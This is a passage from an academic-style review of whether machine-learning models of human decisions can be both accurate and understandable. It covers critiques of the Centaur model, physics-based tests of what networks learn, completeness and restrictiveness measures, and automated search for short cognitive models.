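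These tests measure transfer, and Centaur did better on them than one might expect from the work on gambles. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised models. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for all participants. For the changed tasks, the parameters came from the most similar experiment in the training data.

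Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Centaur does not seem to be a theory in the usual sense, because nobody can read an account of memory or learning from its weights. The case for their description therefore depends on what can be inferred from Centaur's predictions.

### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

A model can predict a person's next choice very well without being able to behave like that person. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines, picks machine A for 50 rounds and then, when B starts to pay better, picks B for 50 rounds. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. If the same rule played the game, starting with A, it would never switch to B. Similarly, a travel model can use habit to predict that yesterday's bus passengers will probably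 take the bus today, without identifying who would stop if the fare rose.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur for this weakness by feeding its own responses back to it. In a game like the one above, one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices in the test data better than the original Llama did. When it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that now paid out less often. Llama adapted more like the data, even though its predictions were worse. The test shows that a model can predict choices well without behaving similarly when it plays by itself. It shows less clearly how far Centaur is from humans, because the data for this game came from a simple learning model instead of people.

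Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with human data from two other tasks. In one, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model but did not show this pattern when it played on its own. In the other, participants sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not been trained on this task. It predicted people's choices less accurately than a specialised model and made far more errors than people.

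The exploration result conflicts with the original paper. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play that task by itself. They found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The similar earnings are compatible with the later finding, because a player can earn that much without reacting to the number of choices left. The difference in exploration is harder to explain and may depend on how each team measured it.

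In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur needs information about the task to predict people's responses. They used four tasks on which it had done especially well. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted responses better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the participants' past responses, it remained better on two.

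They infer that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. The results support this, but Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it must also use the description of the task. The instruction to answer "J" is also an odd test of a model trained to predict people, because the participants never saw it and a model that followed it would have predicted their choices badly.

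### The argument that prediction is not explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that Centaur lacks even elementary limits of human cognition and that, even if it did behave like a person, it is unclear what anyone would have learned. A Kritik Bakis news story, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, gives two of Bowers's examples. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven, and it could give reaction times of one millisecond when prompted. The story also reports his comparison with an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time although they work differently inside.

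Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition must rule something out. Existing theories rule out people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, or memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it. The low restrictiveness score for prospect theory raises the same concern, but on a much smaller scale. Orr and colleagues therefore call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, though they praise the dataset and the effort to put so many experiments into one format. They also note that the original participants often saw pictures and timed displays, and that nobody has given people the text versions that Centaur receives.

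In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on people's choices. Some of these models predicted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and the differences were not always statistically significant. If several systems with different training fit equally well, we cannot conclude from the fit that any one of them works as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring similar mechanisms from similar behaviour the ascription fallacy.

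One can reasonably defend Centaur along Friedman's lines. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely useful although it does not model how proteins fold. A simulated participant could likewise help researchers plan experiments. For that purpose, Centaur's failures in the slot-machine and card tasks matter much more than its lack of a theory, but better training might correct those failures. Centaur is built on a language model from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about what a newer model could do.

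Some critics attack a stronger claim than Binz and colleagues make. Binz and colleagues say that turning Centaur into a unified theory is the next step, and they used it to find responses that a simple model had missed and that a better simple model could explain. Here, researchers use the black box to estimate how much behaviour is predictable and the smaller model to explain it.

### Looking inside the model

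If behaviour cannot identify the process, one could compare the inside of a model with the inside of a brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a standard for doing so. Researchers choose a measure of distance D between two sets of internal activity, then compare

D(model, brain i) with D(brain i, brain j)

across many brains. The model passes if it differs from people's brains no more than those brains differ from each other. It must also match people's behaviour. Feather and colleagues report that in some studies of vision, models already reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between individual animals.

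This test would rule out many models that match only behaviour, but a model could pass it and still decide differently from people, because two systems can represent similar information and use it differently. The result also depends on how distance is measured, and a small study may fail to detect a real difference.

Binz and colleagues predicted brain scans from Centaur's internal activity, and found that training on human choices had improved the predictions. In one task, the predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. Participants pressed buttons with that hand, so the researchers suggest that the predictions may have been accurate there simply because Centaur predicts choices well. In that region, the brain data add little to the behavioural data. Da Pelo and colleagues report that language models not trained on human choices can match brain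 activity to a similar degree.

### Whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws

Nobody knows how people actually decide, so it is hard to tell whether a network has found the true process. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan avoided this problem by using physics, where the law is known. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict each planet's next position very accurately.

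Newton explained such paths with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

To test whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. A network that had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law should have learned this task easily, but this network's predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that described the predicted forces. The result was complicated and made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison method that had access to the true state of each system.

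The result is compatible with the remark by Mullainathan and Spiess that Wang and colleagues quote to defend reading economic information from networks, because the network had certainly learned some structure. That structure was enough to predict the next position, but a physicist could not use it to work out the force on a planet or the path of a rocket.

The test does not rule out some trace of Newton's law in the network, since further training might have failed to bring it out. But choice modellers could use a similar test. They could give a network trained on daily travel choices a few examples of a related decision, such as whether to buy a season ticket, and see whether it learns faster than a network without the earlier training. If commuters weigh time and money in a stable way and the network has captured how they do it, the earlier training should help.

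## Whether a model can be both simple enough to follow and true to behaviour

The two definitions of interpretability conflict in practice only if realistic models must be too large for a person to follow. If commuters choose by a short rule, a short model can match their choices exactly. Researchers have started to measure how much short models leave out, mostly in experiments on gambles, games and learning from rewards, where they can collect many more answers to the same question than a travel survey provides.

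### Completeness

The economist Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues proposed a measure called completeness, which Liang explains in the review of economic models discussed earlier:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline is a naive model, such as one that predicts the same probability for everyone. In the earlier example of a town where each commuter has either a 90 or a 10 per cent probability of taking the bus, predicting 50 per cent for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25, and predicting the true probabilities gives 0.09. The most a model can reduce the score is therefore 0.16. A model that scores 0.13 has reduced it by 0.12, so it is 75 per cent complete.

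When the error is the Brier score, irreducible uncertainty cancels out, and completeness equals one minus the ratio of the model's interpretation loss to the baseline's. Here that is 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75. Completeness therefore expresses closeness to the true probabilities as a proportion, but like the interpretation loss, it ignores slopes.

Travel surveys rarely include enough people in the same circumstances to estimate the lowest possible error, so researchers have to use the error of the best available machine-learning algorithm instead. If a better algorithm exists, this substitute makes the short model look more complete than it is.

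The Swissmetro comparison described earlier gives a rough figure for travel choices. On about 1,840 choices among three options, the logit's log-likelihood was −1,246 and the random forest's was −1,073. Giving each option a one-third chance would score about −2,021. The logit achieves 775 of the random forest's 948-point improvement over that baseline, so it is 82 per cent complete. A baseline that used the market shares would score better and lower this percentage. Still, the logit, a kind of model that planners already use, achieves most of the measured improvement.

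Liang's review lists problems where short economic models are nearly complete, including predicting how much people value gambles with two or three outcomes and how often they cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Short models are far from complete when predicting how much people value gambles with unknown probabilities, how they play an unfamiliar game, and how they choose between the pairs of gambles that Peterson and colleagues studied. Nobody has found a general way to tell in advance whether a short model will be nearly complete for a given problem.

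A short model may score low only because it lacks one idea, so a low score does not prove that behaviour is complicated. In one repeated game, a standard learning model was only about 30 per cent complete. Researchers looked at which inputs mattered most to a more accurate algorithm and noticed that players sorted their moves into two groups and avoided repeating moves from the same group. Adding this pattern to the learning model made it as accurate as the best algorithm. In another study, a simple model of how people play unfamiliar games matched the accuracy of machine learning once it allowed for risk aversion.

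### Restrictiveness

A model can also be nearly complete because it could have fitted anything. The restrictiveness score mentioned earlier, which Fudenberg and two colleagues proposed, checks for this with random patterns of behaviour:

restrictiveness = average error of the model's best fits / average error of the baseline's best fits

Prospect theory scores 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes, so its average error on the random patterns is 28 per cent of the baseline's. The theory is more restrictive for gambles with more outcomes, so a good fit to those gambles is better evidence for it.

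An older measure scored a model by the share of all possible patterns it could reproduce exactly. Liang points out that this can give the same score to a meaningful restriction, such as "demand falls when the price rises", and to an arbitrary one that rules out just as many patterns.

A model can be simulatable without being restrictive. Anyone with a calculator can run prospect theory, for example, but the theory is not very restrictive. Adding a parameter to a model can only make it less restrictive, so modellers have to judge whether the gain in completeness is worth the loss of restrictiveness.

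### A model that switches between named rules

In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) aims for both completeness and restrictiveness on the 9,831 pairs of gambles from Peterson and colleagues' dataset. The model consists of twelve rules, each of which recommends the left gamble, recommends the right one, or abstains. One rule picks the gamble with the better worst outcome, another picks the one whose most likely payoff is higher, and others look at regret or at the most striking difference between payoffs. Two further rules, "always choose left" and "always choose right", represent inattention. None of the rules has adjustable parameters.

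The predicted share of people choosing left is the total weight of the rules that recommend left, divided by the total weight of the rules that do not abstain. A softmax sets the weights from twelve features of the problem, such as the difference in average payoff.

Choice shares can reveal these weights because the rules disagree in different ways on different problems. Suppose there are only three rules, A, B and C, and two problems have the same features. In the first problem, only A recommends left, and 25 per cent of people choose left, so A has a weight of 25 per cent. In the second, A and B both recommend left, and 60 per cent of people choose it, so B has a weight of 35 per cent and C has the remaining 40 per cent. Seror proves a general version of this result, assuming that people use the rules on the list.

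On new problems, the model's mean squared error was 0.01168. Peterson and colleagues' mixture of classic theories, which uses neural networks, had an error of 0.01139, while expected utility theory with a learned utility curve had 0.02215. Taking expected utility as the baseline and the mixture as the best possible model, Seror calculates a completeness of

(0.02215 − 0.01168) / (0.02215 − 0.01139) = 97 per cent

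However, an ensemble of decision trees in the same study outperformed the mixture. Its error was 0.0096, which lowers the figure to 83 per cent.

Seror also tested restrictiveness by shuffling the choice shares among the problems. The rule model scored about 1.0, meaning it fitted the shuffled data no better than a constant did, while the mixture scored about 0.2. The rule model's accuracy on the real data is therefore not a result of being flexible enough to fit any pattern.

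A person could run this model, but the multiplications would take 22 minutes at ten seconds each. Eleven of the rules each use a weighted sum of twelve features, which makes 132 multiplications. Participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment seemed to struggle at fewer operations, roughly 100. The model does better on decomposability, because every rule has a plain meaning.

The meaning of the weights is less certain. The two inattention rules together receive 54 per cent of the weight. If the model used only those two, its prediction would be an ordinary logit in the twelve features, because the softmax would compare two weighted sums. The inattention rules can therefore raise or lower the predicted share for reasons unrelated to inattention. Removing them raises the error to 0.0201 and, by Seror's formula, cuts completeness from 97 to 19 per cent. Some of that loss could reflect real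 inattention, since without these rules the model must predict a unanimous choice whenever the remaining rules agree.

Seror acknowledges that the inattention rules may absorb prediction errors and bases the case for the model's interpretability on the other ten rules. Another way of estimating the weights gives inattention only 23 per cent of the weight. A statistical test also rejects the assumed formula for how most of the weights vary with the features. The data are averages over many people, so they cannot show whether each person switches between rules or different people use different rules.

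### Recurrent networks with a few units

Small networks offer another way to combine simplicity and realism without a list of rules. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted a separate network to each animal or person in six tasks. A recurrent network stores one number per unit and updates these numbers after every trial.

Monkeys, rats and mice performed three of the tasks. In the simplest, one option was rewarded more often than the other until the odds swapped without warning. In the second, each action usually led to one of two places, and the chance of a reward depended on the place. The third was similar, but the places the actions usually led to also sometimes swapped. People performed related tasks with more options.

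Li and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 classical models of learning in the animal tasks and more than ten in the human ones. A network with two units predicted the monkeys' choices best. For rats in the two-stage task, two units did about as well as any larger number, while networks for mice in the most complex animal task needed four. Each of these networks beat every classical model that kept the same number of quantities in memory, though Li and colleagues describe some of the improvements as numerically modest.

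To read a strategy from a network, they plot its preference between two options,

L = log(probability of A / probability of B)

and how L changes after each kind of trial. In the simplest task there are only four kinds, because the animal chose A or B and either received a reward or did not. A network with one unit therefore reduces to four curves, which show the change in L for every current value of L. With a printed copy, a person can trace the predicted choices from trial to trial without doing the network's arithmetic. This is close to simulatability, even though the network has about 40 parameters.

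The curves for one monkey showed that unrewarded choices moved its preference towards indifference. Classical reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually raise or lower the value of each option, predicts this. An animal that reasoned perfectly about the odds would instead have treated a failure with A as evidence for B.

A two-unit network revealed a pattern that the classical models had missed. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option v_A drifted towards the value of the other option v_B:

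new v_A = v_A + φ × (v_B − v_A)

Suppose v_A is 0.8, v_B is 0.4 and φ is 0.25. Then v_A drifts a quarter of the way towards v_B, to 0.7, whereas the usual assumption that values fade towards zero gives 0.6. When Li and colleagues added this drift to a classical model, the model predicted nearly as well as the two-unit network. They had used the network to find the missing term, and the resulting formula was short enough for a person to calculate.

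They also had evidence besides how well the networks fit the data. When they simulated animals that followed known strategies, the small networks predicted behaviour as well as the true model did, and the best network had the right number of units. Networks fitted to real animals reproduced how choices changed around the time the odds swapped. In another pattern, a reward after an unusual transition left an animal indifferent between the options. This pattern was stronger in animals that performed the task better.

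Human choices were harder to reduce to a few units. Networks with 5 to 20 units fitted them best, which is too many interacting quantities for anyone to trace on a graph. Li and colleagues summarised these networks with linear regressions, which is post-hoc interpretation. In one task, the small networks also needed up to 3,000 trials from a single animal to beat the classical models, or 350 with the help of a larger network trained on every animal. By comparison, the Singapore travel survey had at most seven answers per person.

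A readable component can also mislead. In *Predictive and Interpretable*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) took a classical learning model of people choosing among four options and replaced its parts one at a time with networks. Some hybrids fitted about as well as a fully general network. In one hybrid, the learned updating rule kept low-valued options low even after a large reward. Eckstein and colleagues point out that this apparent fact about learning could instead come from a group of participants who paid little attention to rewards.

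### Neural-network utility

The economists Shaowei Ke and Chen Zhao approached the problem from theory, asking in 2024 what someone's choices would have to look like for a neural network to represent their preferences. Expected utility theory relies on an axiom called independence, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which one a person prefers. People often violate it. For example, most people prefer a sure million dollars to the gamble on the right:

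| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $1.5 million, 87% of $1 million, 3% of nothing |
| Second choice | 13% chance of $1 million, 87% of nothing | 10% chance of $1.5 million, 90% of nothing |

Yet most people take the riskier option in the second choice. It differs from the first only in that, in both options, an 87 per cent chance of a million dollars has become an 87 per cent chance of nothing. One explanation is that people find certainty especially appealing.

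Ke and Zhao weakened the axiom so that it only has to hold among gambles close to each other. They proved that a complete, transitive and continuous preference satisfies the weaker axiom exactly when a network of the kind described earlier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute its utility. Each unit in the first layer applies one attitude to risk, and later layers combine these attitudes.

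*Logit neural-network utility* (Hsieh, Ke and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to choice probabilities. Its axioms include the logit's fixed ratio between the probabilities of two options. The axioms do not limit the network's size, and a large enough network can approximate any continuous utility function. They therefore guarantee that the network represents coherent preferences, but not that a person can follow it or that it rules out much behaviour.

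Hsieh and colleagues trained small versions on 169 pairs of gambles from laboratory experiments and tested them on 45 others. They designed some first-layer units to respond to near-certainty and others to losses relative to a reference point. With one ordinary layer on top, the average test error was 0.0174, compared with 0.0198 for both a simple expected utility model and cumulative prospect theory. Adding more layers raised it to 0.0203. The error's standard deviation between training runs was 0.0017, so the improvement is suggestive but not large.

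This supports the idea that a realistic model doesn't have to be deep, but the network is still too large to work through by hand. The second layer has 15 units with 23 inputs each, so a person evaluating both gambles would have to do 690 multiplications for that layer alone.

The best of the 15 trained networks had an error of 0.0116 on the 25 test problems that involved both gains and losses, compared with 0.0224 for expected utility theory. On the other 20 problems, the two models' errors were almost the same. Hsieh and colleagues selected this network by its test error, so its advantage on the mixed problems is probably overstated. But the result suggests where expected utility theory needs improving, which an overall error would not show.

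### Automated search for short models

Researchers increasingly use language models to search for short programs or equations that predict behaviour. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the best-scoring ones are kept. A summary by Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) reports that a simple unconstrained neural network still predicted behaviour significantly better than the discovered programs. In that study, at least, the models that were easier to follow were less true to behaviour.

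Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, added checks for problems that a good fit can hide. Their system, DisCo, rejects programs that use information a participant could not have had, such as the outcome of a later trial. It also asks the language model to simplify programs whose parameters largely duplicate each other or hardly vary between people. DisCo scores the remaining programs by the Bayesian information criterion,

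BIC = k log n − 2 log L

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the likelihood. Lower scores are better, so each extra parameter has to earn its place.

Kwon and colleagues ran the search from a null model and from standard psychological models, then tested the results on new participants:

| Task | Standard model | Search from null model | Search from standard model |
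|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Every search improved on the standard model on average, though the standard planning model was a simplified version. Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the fitted parameters correlated with separate psychological measures of the same people. The associations were less consistent when they removed the check for impossible information. This is some evidence that the check makes the parameters more meaningful, but a correlation does not show that a parameter measures the process it is named after.

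Searches can also produce programs for individual answers. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied people's mistakes on puzzles in which a solver sees examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids, then applies it to a new grid. For each mistake, a language model edited a few lines of the correct program to search for a version that gave the same wrong answer. It found one for 49 per cent of the 7,402 mistakes.

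A person can check these programs line by line. But reproducing someone's mistake is no evidence that a program matches their reasoning, because the search discarded every program that didn't reproduce it. LeGris and colleagues therefore compared the programs' lengths. On puzzles for which people had written correct programs, the programs that reproduced mistakes were 19 per cent shorter than the human-written ones, while those the same procedure found for correct answers were 5 per cent shorter. This suggests that people often oversimplify the rule.

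Less encouragingly, only 23 per cent of the reproduced mistakes came from programs that also worked on at least one of the examples the participant had seen. The other programs may describe slips, or rules that nobody would have inferred from those examples. A mistake that the search could reproduce typically had two matching programs, and LeGris and colleagues say that their method does not show how a person arrived at a rule. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes the general problem that a search can find different programs that behave identically, and suggests putting more constraints on the search.

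Other searches start from equations or from trained networks. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) infer from the equations they found that people learn from rewards nonlinearly. The SPICE method trains networks to predict choices, then looks for short equations that describe what the networks learned.

### Building blocks chosen by the designer

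A sceptic can object that these models are readable only because their designers chose readable parts. A model built from rules about regret and striking payoffs will describe people in those terms, whatever those people were thinking. In the network utility model, for instance, most estimated reference points were close to zero. This is consistent with people treating zero as the boundary between gains and losses, but training started from random values around zero and changed them very slowly, so the estimates may partly reflect those starting values.

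Automated search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kwon and colleagues found that starting from a standard theory helped in one task but hurt in the other two. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues found that prompts that described the data and suggested reinforcement learning led to better programs than uninformative prompts. Language models are also trained on much of the psychological literature and may repeat its ideas. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models Using Large Language Models* (Rmus, 2025) describes controls for this kind of contamination and tests of whether the method could recover known models from simulated data.

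The usual reply is to test the model on independent data. If its parts were only convenient labels for patterns in one dataset, its predictions should get much worse elsewhere. Seror took models trained on the online choices and tested them, without retraining, on 180 problems from laboratory experiments with 686 participants:

| Model | Error on new online problems | Error on laboratory problems |
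|---|---|---|
| Mixture of theories | 0.0114 | 0.0943 |
| Random rule model | 0.0117 | 0.0148 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.0134 | 0.0173 |
| Expected utility with learned curve | 0.0222 | 0.0318 |

The rule model had the lowest error in the laboratory, which supports the idea that it captures something general about how people choose between gambles. But the unrestricted network transferred almost as well, so a model did not need readable parts to transfer well. The mixture transferred badly. Its Brier score for individual laboratory choices was 0.271, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50 per cent every time. An error that large could come from a technical problem in moving the model between datasets, so it is weak evidence that flexible models transfer badly.

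The rule model could also improve on laboratory choices. In the earlier transfer study, a network tuned on laboratory choices had an error of only 0.0053 on held-out problems, although the problems were not exactly the same. The rule model may do worse because its weights reflect the inattention of online workers. If so, retraining it on the laboratory data should mainly reduce the weight of the two inattention rules. If the other ten rules also changed a lot relative to one another, it would be harder to take their names literally.

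Successful transfer shows that a model's predictions are general, but a different set of rules might transfer equally well. Confirming a new prediction that depends on a particular building block is stronger evidence for that block. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes DataDIVER, a search for short programs that rewards both fit and simplicity. The researchers derived new predictions from the programs and confirmed some of them by reanalysing existing data. The model of unfamiliar games was already simple enough for people to follow when researchers added a term for risk aversion, and the improvement carried over to games that were not used to develop it.
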